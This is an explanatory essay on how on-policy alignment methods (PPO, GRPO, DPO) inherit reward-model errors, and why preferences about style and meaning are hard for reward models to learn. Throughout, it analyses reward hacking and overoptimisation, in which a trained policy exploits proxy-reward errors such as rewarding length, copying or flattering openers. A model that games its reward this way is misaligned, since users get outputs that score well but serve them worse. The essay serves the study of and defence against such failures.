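# How on-policy alignment depends on its reward model, and why reward models struggle with style and meaning

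## Reward models and on-policy training

On-policy alignment is a family of methods for adjusting a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text. The model writes responses to prompts, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses. The reward model's scores stand in for human judgement because people cannot grade the millions of responses that a training run may produce.

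A common argument about these methods is that the policy learns its reward model's errors, since the scores are its only evidence of what people want, and that these errors are hardest to remove where preferences concern style and subtle differences in meaning. On this view, the main remedy is better reward modelling. The argument depends on a gap between the true reward, which is the score a response would get from the human judgement that training is meant to serve, and the proxy reward, which is the score that training actually maximises.

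*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed separating learning what a user wants from learning how to achieve it. It explicitly assumed that a model can learn user intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers a complete and accurate model of human preferences impossible. Both positions can be right, because an incomplete model may still be good enough for a given use. Much then depends on how accurate the model needs to be, and for which preferences.

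### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of the pipeline OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, and later work mostly uses variations of it. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This supervised stage gives the policy a reasonable starting point. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt in a larger set. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a contractor can produce a lot of data from one prompt.

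The comparisons train the reward model, which is usually a language model with a changed last layer. Where the original layer outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary, the new one outputs a single number. To connect that number with a choice between two responses, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ at

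$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, which nobody observes directly. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent; a difference of one point gives 73 per cent and a difference of three points 95 per cent. The reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

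where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the response that the labeler chose and $y_l$ the one the labeler passed over. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above its rival.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. The data show which reply labelers chose, but not why. If labelers chose replies for their accuracy and the accurate replies happened to be longer, a reward model can fit the comparisons by scoring length. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) calls this kind of mistake causal misidentification and lists it among the reasons learned rewards may fail on new prompts and responses.

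In the InstructGPT project, reward models predicted labelers' choices nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another. Labelers agreed on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labelers at a time. The models predicted those labelers' choices 72.4 per cent of the time and the remaining labelers' choices 69.6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but the wrong predictions reflect both model error and disagreement among labelers, since a single score per response cannot match the preferences of two people who want different things.

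### From a score to a policy

In the last stage the policy answers fresh prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Left to maximise the score alone, the policy can drift into text unlike anything the labelers compared, where the scores are unreliable. Training therefore adds a cost for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

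$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the prompts here come from $D$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model after its supervised stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The subscript $y\sim\pi$ means that the average is over responses the current policy writes, which makes the method on-policy.

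This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that rises exponentially with the score, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Negating the objective and dividing by $\beta$ gives the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

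An example shows how strongly the exponential amplifies differences in reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scaled their rewards so that scores on the original model's outputs had a standard deviation of one, and in one summarisation task they set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the original model was equally likely to write two summaries and one scores a standard deviation higher, the optimal policy is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to write the higher-scoring one. Real training stops short of this optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues showed in a test with a known reward, but it still pushes the policy towards higher-scoring summaries, whether the extra point reflects quality or a mistake. Researchers call it overoptimisation when a policy follows the proxy so far that the true reward starts to fall, and the point at which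 this happens has to be found by experiment.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for ordinary text because there are too many possible continuations. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, continuations were only 24 tokens long, but a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than $10^{112}$ possible continuations of that length. Algorithms therefore approach the optimum by sampling, and the common ones differ in how they use the score.

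- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) compares each response's score with a prediction from a further network, the value model, and makes responses that beat the prediction more likely, in steps of limited size.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model and compares each response with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in that work.
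- Online DPO turns the scores into a choice. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, take the highest- and lowest-scoring of the policy's fresh responses as winner and loser, and the update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

Some variants replace the reward model with another judge. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompt a language model to pick the better of two samples. That model's blind spots matter in the same way as a reward model's.

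In its original form, GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 therefore produce the same training signal as four with scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2. When all the responses in a group give the same correct content, whatever still separates their scores, perhaps a warmer opening or an extra bulleted list, produces as strong a training signal as a large difference in quality would.

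Standard DPO (direct preference optimisation) takes another route. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum so that the reward stands alone:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons:

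$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This has the same form as the reward model's loss, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, which is fitted to the same kind of data and can learn the same errors from it. Unlike in on-policy training, $D$ is a fixed dataset collected beforehand. The policy generates no responses during training, and no separate model scores new ones. Whether offline training avoids reward errors or only changes their form is an empirical question.

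### Two meanings of "on-policy"

The term "on-policy" causes confusion because researchers apply it to two different sets of data. In reinforcement learning, it means that the responses used in each update come from the most recent version of the policy, as in PPO. Lambert notes a looser use for preference data, where it means that labelers compared responses from the current family of models, so that the reward model learns from the kind of text it will later score. Without further qualification, an on-policy method trains the policy on its own samples.

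A project can train a policy on its own samples without also training the reward model on them. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its own samples with PPO, but most of the comparisons used to train the reward model came from earlier, supervised models. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative form of GRPO that trains both the policy and the reward model on the current policy's samples. It keeps training the reward model because an old one may no longer suffice once the policy has changed, and it mixes in 10 per cent of older data.

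Ziegler and colleagues tested whether retraining the reward model during policy training helps. In one condition, they retrained it 19 times as labelers compared new samples from the current policy. In the other, they trained it only on comparisons of samples from the original model. Labelers preferred the summaries from the first condition by roughly two to one, although the team warned that results varied considerably between runs. For short continuations in a given style, they found no difference.

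The summaries also showed a limit of fresh data. Samples from the current policy keep a reward model close to what labelers choose, but they cannot correct choices that don't reflect the intended notion of quality. The policy with the continually retrained reward model copied 98 per cent of its sentences whole from the source on news articles and 71 per cent on Reddit posts. Labelers preferred its output to human-written reference summaries 84 and 96 per cent of the time, respectively. This was partly because copied sentences are usually true and nobody had told the labelers to penalise copying. But Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and they concluded that the labels did not match the notion of quality they had in mind.

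### Answers that no program can check

Some tasks need no learned reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a policy on mathematics problems with known answers. A program compared the policy's final answer with the reference, treating 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, and returned one for a match and zero otherwise. Programmers can similarly test code by running it. For everyday requests that people had typed into ChatGPT, the team had no reference answers, so it used a reward model trained on preferences.

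Whether a response can be checked automatically does not depend entirely on its subject matter. Lanchantin and colleagues left out problems that ask for a proof, because matching a final answer does not verify a proof. A creative request, meanwhile, can contain a checkable element. Lambert gives the example of a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must begin with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter but not whether the poem is good, and the same holds for tone, taste and tact. Many requests depend on such qualities. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the customer prompts in the InstructGPT data, against about 18 per cent for classification and question answering.

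Preferences about these uncheckable qualities can be stylistic or semantic. A stylistic preference is between responses that convey the same content in a different manner. If someone asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, one answer is "Yes. Cool it quickly and freeze it in portions." Another is "Great question! Absolutely, just cool it quickly and freeze it in portions!" Both give the same advice, so a reader who favours one is responding to its tone. A semantic preference is about what the words mean or imply. A man writing to a sister who held her wedding without him could say "I was sad to miss your wedding, and I'd like to talk", or "I was sad to be shut out of your wedding, and I'd like to talk". The two hardly differ in length or register, but in the second he accuses her of excluding him. A reward model has to score that difference correctly, but a labeler working quickly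 may not notice it.

Early evidence suggests that reward models can learn some broad styles. Using only 5,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a "positive and happy" or a "vividly descriptive" way, and labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. But the labels were noisy even for such broad targets. When the researchers picked the most positive of four continuations, they agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time and with the hired labelers 38 per cent of the time, while chance would give 25 per cent.

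## Theory: how reward errors pass into the trained model

The formula for the optimal policy shows how far a scoring error can change what a model writes. Let $e(x,y)$ be the reward model's error on response $y$ to prompt $x$, so that the proxy reward is the true reward plus the error, $r = r^* + e$. Substituting this sum into the formula splits the exponential into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{e(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

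Without the last factor, this would be the optimal policy for the true reward. A reward error of $e$ multiplies a response's odds, relative to a correctly scored response, by $\exp(e/\beta)$.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two equally good answers, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 too high. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the error multiplies that answer's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the optimal policy chooses it over the other 88 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the factor is $e^4$, or about 55, and the share rises to 98 per cent. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, an error of 0.2 corresponds to people choosing the overscored answer only 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, and several hundred labelers would have to compare the same two answers to distinguish that difference reliably from chance.

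Because the two answers are equally good, this error does not lower the average true reward. It reduces variety, which cannot be measured by scoring each response separately. The effect is easier to see with a feature that many responses share. Suppose a tenth of the starting model's answers open by praising the question, and these are as good as the rest but the reward model scores them 0.2 too high. The optimal policy then opens that way 45 per cent of the time at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 86 per cent of the time at 0.05.

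An error can also reverse a preference if the true difference is small enough. For example, an answer might be 0.1 worse than its rival but score 0.2 too high. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, training on the true reward would produce that answer 27 per cent of the time, while training on the proxy would produce it 73 per cent of the time. If the answer were two points worse, perhaps because it got a fact wrong, the policy would almost never write it, even with the same error. Errors of a given size therefore do the most damage among responses of similar quality, and many choices of tone and wording are between such responses.

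### Training on the policy's own samples

Standard DPO aims for an optimum of the same form, but on-policy methods approach theirs through a feedback loop that offline training lacks. If the reward model overscores a kind of response, that kind appears more often in the next batch, earns more high scores and becomes more likely again.

In GRPO, normalising scores strengthens the loop for rare responses. If 63 of the 64 responses in a group have the same score and one scores higher, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that response a training signal of about 8, however small its lead.

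The loop also moves the policy's outputs away from the text the reward model was trained on. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call this mismatch reward shift. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, cite an example from AlpacaFarm, a set of data and code for testing such methods. Responses grew longer under PPO, so the reward model ended up scoring texts unlike its training data.

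Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot match human judgement exactly, whatever its parameters. The parameters that best fit the starting policy's responses will then generally differ from those that best fit a later policy's responses. Training can therefore miss the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons and training steps.

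### Selecting on noise

High scores are partly the product of luck even on familiar kinds of response. Among many responses with noisy scores, those at the top tend to be both good and overscored. Researchers call the resulting disappointment regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for it. Let $X$ be the true reward and $Z$ the noise, independent of each other and normally distributed. Among responses whose proxy score $X+Z$ equals $c$, the average true reward is

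$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=c]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(c-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The proof uses a standard property of normal variables, that the best prediction of $X$ from $X+Z$ is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of $X$ and $X+Z$, which equals $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, divided by $\mathrm{Var}(X+Z)$. If the true reward $X$ has a variance of 1 and the noise $Z$ has a variance of 0.25, the slope is 1/1.25, so 80 per cent of an apparent gain is real on average. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, 1.6 points better.

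The proportion of an apparent gain that is real depends on how much the responses really differ. Suppose the policy already gets the facts right and its responses vary only in style, with a true variance of 0.04 and the same noise as before. Then only 14 per cent of an apparent gain is real.

The slope is positive even when it is small, so under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true reward. Noise of this kind wastes part of the training effort but never makes the policy worse. But Gao and colleagues measured true reward rising and then falling, so some assumption failed or another mechanism was at work. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that held in the training data stops holding at extreme values. For example, longer answers may always be better within the range that labelers compared, and a reward model that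 learns this will keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that periodically retraining the reward model on fresh data reduces the loss they attribute mainly to extremal errors but leaves the regressional loss unchanged.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How bad the outcome can get depends partly on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compare heavy-tailed and light-tailed distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$, and light-tailed otherwise. In their first theorem, they prove that if scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies that combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

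To prove it, they build a policy that writes responses scoring above a high threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$ and otherwise behaves almost exactly like the starting policy. These rare responses add at least about $c$ to the average score. If $\bar F(t)$ is the starting policy's chance of exceeding $t$, the KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. If a policy raises the share of responses scoring above 100,000 to one in 10,000, its average score rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.002. With an exponential tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

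If the true reward is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes only from the error, the new policy's average true reward stays close to the starting policy's, because the two policies differ on so few responses. The proxy reward rises enormously with practically no benefit to the user. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Whether training would find one depends on how training proceeds, and Kwa and colleagues think a different outcome is more likely under the usual KL-penalised objective.

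If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward rises without limit as $\beta$ falls towards zero. Under these conditions, even a very inaccurate reward model would lead to good responses if $\beta$ were small enough.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, hence light-tailed. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked normal for the Pythia model but were ambiguous for Starling. Because random sampling rarely reaches extremes, they then searched for token sequences that maximized Starling's score. The best one they found scored only about two points above average and was extremely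 improbable. A model that wrote it one per cent of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the measurements were of total scores rather than errors. It also doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, since light tails and independence together would rule it out. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence does not hold. In their example, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The reward model is accurate except on responses within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of two. The highest scores then go mostly to responses in this middle range with large positive errors, and quality stays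 within one standard deviation of the average however hard one selects on the score.

### Low average error can hide a large loss

Limiting scores to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, but a rare error within that range can still dominate training. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the starting model's responses have a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in 10,000 has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a 1. The mean squared error over these responses is 0.0001, and the reward model misranks only about one random pair in 5,000.

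At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimal policy writes the worthless responses 1.5 per cent of the time. At 0.05, it writes them 69 per cent of the time, and the average true reward drops from 0.5 to 0.16. An on-policy run would easily sample them, because drawing 64 responses to each of 10,000 prompts would produce about 64 worthless ones before training had changed the policy.

Tang and colleagues prove a general bound on this kind of failure. For a given policy, the KL terms cancel when one compares the proxy objective with the true one, so the gap between the two is just the average error over that policy's own responses. The bound relates it to the error on the reward model's training data:

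$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[e]\Big|\;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}\,.$$

The coverage factor $C$ measures how far the policy has moved from the training data. It is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data. $C$ equals 1 when the two distributions are the same. To prove the bound, Tang and colleagues rewrite the average over the policy's responses as a weighted average over the training data and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. They assume the training data cover everything the policy writes and $C$ is finite.

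In the example, the root mean squared error is only 0.01, but at a $\beta$ of 0.05 the coverage factor is about 69. The proxy overstates the true reward by 0.69, the most the bound allows. The bound is often loose, but it can be exact when errors are concentrated on responses that training makes common.

The example generalises to show that a small average training error does not by itself guarantee low regret, the shortfall from the best true reward that a policy could achieve. Suppose a flawed class of responses has probability $p$ under the starting policy and scores $g$ points above the rest. Training multiplies the odds of that class by $\exp(g/\beta)$, so it dominates once $\beta$ falls below about $g/\log(1/p)$. For any average training error above zero, there is therefore a flawed class rare enough to fit within that error and a $\beta$ low enough to make it dominate. At a fixed $\beta$,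 a sufficiently rare flaw does little harm, but it must be far rarer as $\beta$ falls. With $g$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.05, the class must be much rarer than one response in 22,000. Halving $\beta$ squares that figure, to about one in 485 million.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as a gap between the responses researchers use to measure a reward model and the responses on which a policy optimises it. The paper lists Fluri and colleagues (2025) among those who have studied versions of this gap for a fixed reward model.

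### Unhackable proxies

A stricter requirement is that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward, wherever training goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if one policy can have a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward, and unhackable otherwise. They prove that in environments with finitely many states and actions, if the available policies include all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy or both rank all policies identically.

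Even a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can fail this test. Say three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1 in true reward and 2 in proxy reward. A policy that gives the worst answer half the time and the best answer the other half averages 1.5 in both. Moving from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

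The proof relies on average reward being a sum of the rewards for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes that action. Policies with equal average reward therefore lie on flat, parallel surfaces in the space of those frequencies. If the surfaces for the two rewards meet at an angle, moving in some direction always raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward does not prevent this, because that region still contains moves in every direction.

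Skalse and colleagues show that allowing only a finite set of policies guarantees that a useful unhackable proxy other than the true reward exists. One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points and the proxy gives one point for each, the proxy is unhackable, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 points, the proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, even though those two rooms together are worth only 2.5. A proxy can safely ignore differences in value only when they are too small to outweigh what it counts.

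This definition is a very demanding standard for reward models, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is giving a low score to an excellent policy that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more lenient test for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) words it, such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the starting policy. A flawed reward model therefore passes as long as training on it does no net harm.

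### Errors that make no difference

A reward model does not have to be perfect, because some errors have no effect on the optimal policy. For example, scoring every answer to one prompt five points too high leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. A reward model can therefore train a policy well on both a poem prompt and a tax summary prompt, even if its scores are useless for comparing a poem with a tax summary.

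The scale of the scores does matter. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant, so two reward models that agree on every ranking can lead to different policies. Training therefore requires the right score differences between responses to the same prompt.

On-policy training needs accurate rewards only for responses that the policy comes close to writing. A class of responses with a starting probability of one in a billion needs a reward lead of about 21 times $\beta$ to become as common as all other responses together, which is 2.1 points at a $\beta$ of 0.1. A pleasant phrase that appears in one answer in ten needs a lead of only about 0.2 at the same $\beta$. A reward model can therefore give absurd scores to random strings of tokens without doing harm, if their lead stays below the threshold for such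 rare responses.

### Accuracy and the speed of learning

Correct rankings are also insufficient because a policy has little to learn from when its likely responses all have nearly the same score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum time tenfold. The gradient, which determines the direction and size of each update, shrinks with the variance, and they show that it cannot recover quickly during training.

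Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Razin and colleagues also construct an almost wholly inaccurate reward model that quickly trains a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. Training is fast because the reward model scores one good response much higher than all the others. Since the variance depends on which responses are likely, a reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another.

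They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did, so it was perfectly accurate, but its scores were closer together. All had the same overall scale. Training on the sixth raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned proxies raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner than those from ArmoRM and could reverse.

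The same experiment shows how a benchmark can mislead:

| Reward model's training pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| All from UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The second model would score much higher on a test on UltraFeedback. But Razin and colleagues found that reward models like it, which are accurate on other systems' text but less accurate on the policy's own, were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

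High reward variance doesn't guarantee better training either, because errors also add variance. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every starting policy, but its inaccuracy limited the gain in true reward. Which of the four worked best varied with the starting policy. These experiments used policies with up to about 3 billion parameters and a learned model as the "true" reward, so the effect sizes may not carry over to larger models and human judges.

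### What "good enough" would mean

Whether a reward model is good enough depends on the starting policy, $\beta$ and the length of training. *Correlated Proxies* implies the lowest standard, that the trained policy should do no worse than the starting one. A developer who wants most of the available improvement needs a better reward model than that standard requires.

Reward errors do little harm if, for each prompt, they are nearly equal on all the responses that matter. Suppose each prompt's errors on these responses lie within an interval of width $w$. The policy that is optimal for the proxy then falls short of the policy that is optimal for the true reward by at most $w$, measured in true reward minus the KL penalty. To see this, add a constant to each prompt's proxy scores so that no error exceeds $w/2$ in either direction. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Replacing the true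 reward with the proxy now changes any policy's result by at most $w/2$. The policy that is optimal for the true reward therefore loses at most $w/2$ when scored by the proxy. The proxy's optimal policy does at least as well on the proxy, and loses at most another $w/2$ when scored by the true reward.

Whether a given $w$ is acceptable depends on how much better the preferred answer is. If correct answers are worth two points more than incorrect ones, a guarantee of losing at most 0.2 is excellent. If the best phrasing of a condolence letter is worth only 0.2 more than an ordinary one, the same guarantee is useless, because errors that large could cancel the whole improvement. A reward model with the same size of error on both tasks could therefore be accurate enough to teach correctness but not tact, even in the same training run.

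The condition has to hold on the responses the policy writes late in training, and the scores for those responses must still differ enough for the policy to learn. Ordinary preference data cannot confirm this directly. Tang and colleagues point out that pairwise labels do not usually reveal even the squared error in their bound. A developer would need people to compare the trained policy's own responses, including rare kinds that a benchmark average would hide.

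## Theory: what comparison data leave undetermined about taste

A labeler who picks one of two answers supplies at most one bit of information. The choice shows which answer the labeler preferred, but not why or how strongly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) estimated how much a choice reveals about the strength of a preference, using a perceptual experiment in which the true difference was known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. A choice carried about 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. Judging bars is much simpler than judging prose, but many preference datasets record only the choice.

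Repeated choices can reveal how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If 73 per cent of labelers choose one answer over another, the Bradley–Terry model infers a reward gap of one point. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that this inference relies on labelers making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes. If labelers always chose the better answer, even unlimited comparisons would reveal little more than the order of the answers. A policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that in real datasets, often at most one person judges a given text, so a reward model has to estimate the strength of preferences by pooling judgments of texts that it represents as similar.

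This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy, but when the preferences are about style, these functions can lead to very different policies.

### Two rewards that fit the same choices

Imagine a dataset of ten comparisons. In eight of them, the labeler chooses an answer that has one more useful fact than its rival and is 100 words longer. In the other two, the shorter answer has the extra fact. The labeler picks the shorter answer in one of these, but a different labeler, reading quickly, picks the longer answer in the other.

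One reward function could give a point for each useful fact, and another a point for each 100 words. Each predicts nine of the ten choices correctly, and their losses are identical because every score gap is one point. But they disagree about a new pair in which one answer gives three useful facts in 200 words and the other gives two in 500. The reward for facts implies that 73 per cent of people will choose the short answer, while the reward for length implies that 95 per cent will choose the long one.

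More comparisons like the first eight would not help identify the right reward function, because any weighted average of the two functions fits them equally well. If $w$ is the weight on facts, the short answer in the new pair leads by $w - 3(1-w) = 4w - 3$ points. The reward function must therefore put more than three quarters of its weight on facts to rank this pair correctly. Only comparisons in which length and usefulness conflict can show whether the weight should be that high.

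Predictions can also diverge without a misleading feature. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example that can be read as two good answers, each compared only with a bad one. People choose the first good answer over the bad one 99 per cent of the time and the second 98 per cent of the time. One reward model learns 99.99 per cent for the first answer and another learns 98.01 per cent, both within about one percentage point of the data. Yet the first model predicts that over 95 per cent of people would choose the first good answer over the second, while the other predicts an even split. When a preference is nearly unanimous, a tiny change in its probability means a large change in score. Comparisons with bad answers are therefore a poor way to learn which of two good styles people prefer.

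### Causes and correlations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat these problems as questions of cause and effect. A reward model has to predict what a labeler would choose if one feature of an answer changed and the rest stayed the same, for example if the answer became shorter but no less complete. Preference data contain only choices between the answers that people happened to see. Those choices are enough to predict choices between new texts under four conditions:

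- **Consistency.** The recorded label is the choice that this person would make when shown this pair.
- **No unobserved confounding.** Nothing unrecorded influences both which pairs a person judges and which answers that person prefers.
- **Latent sufficiency.** A limited set of features of the prompt and response determines the reward.
- **Latent positivity.** Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

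These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Still, ordinary data collection can easily violate them. For instance, complete answers are rarely short, so few comparisons show how much people value completeness apart from length. A reward model may then use length as a proxy for completeness, which is the causal misidentification described earlier.

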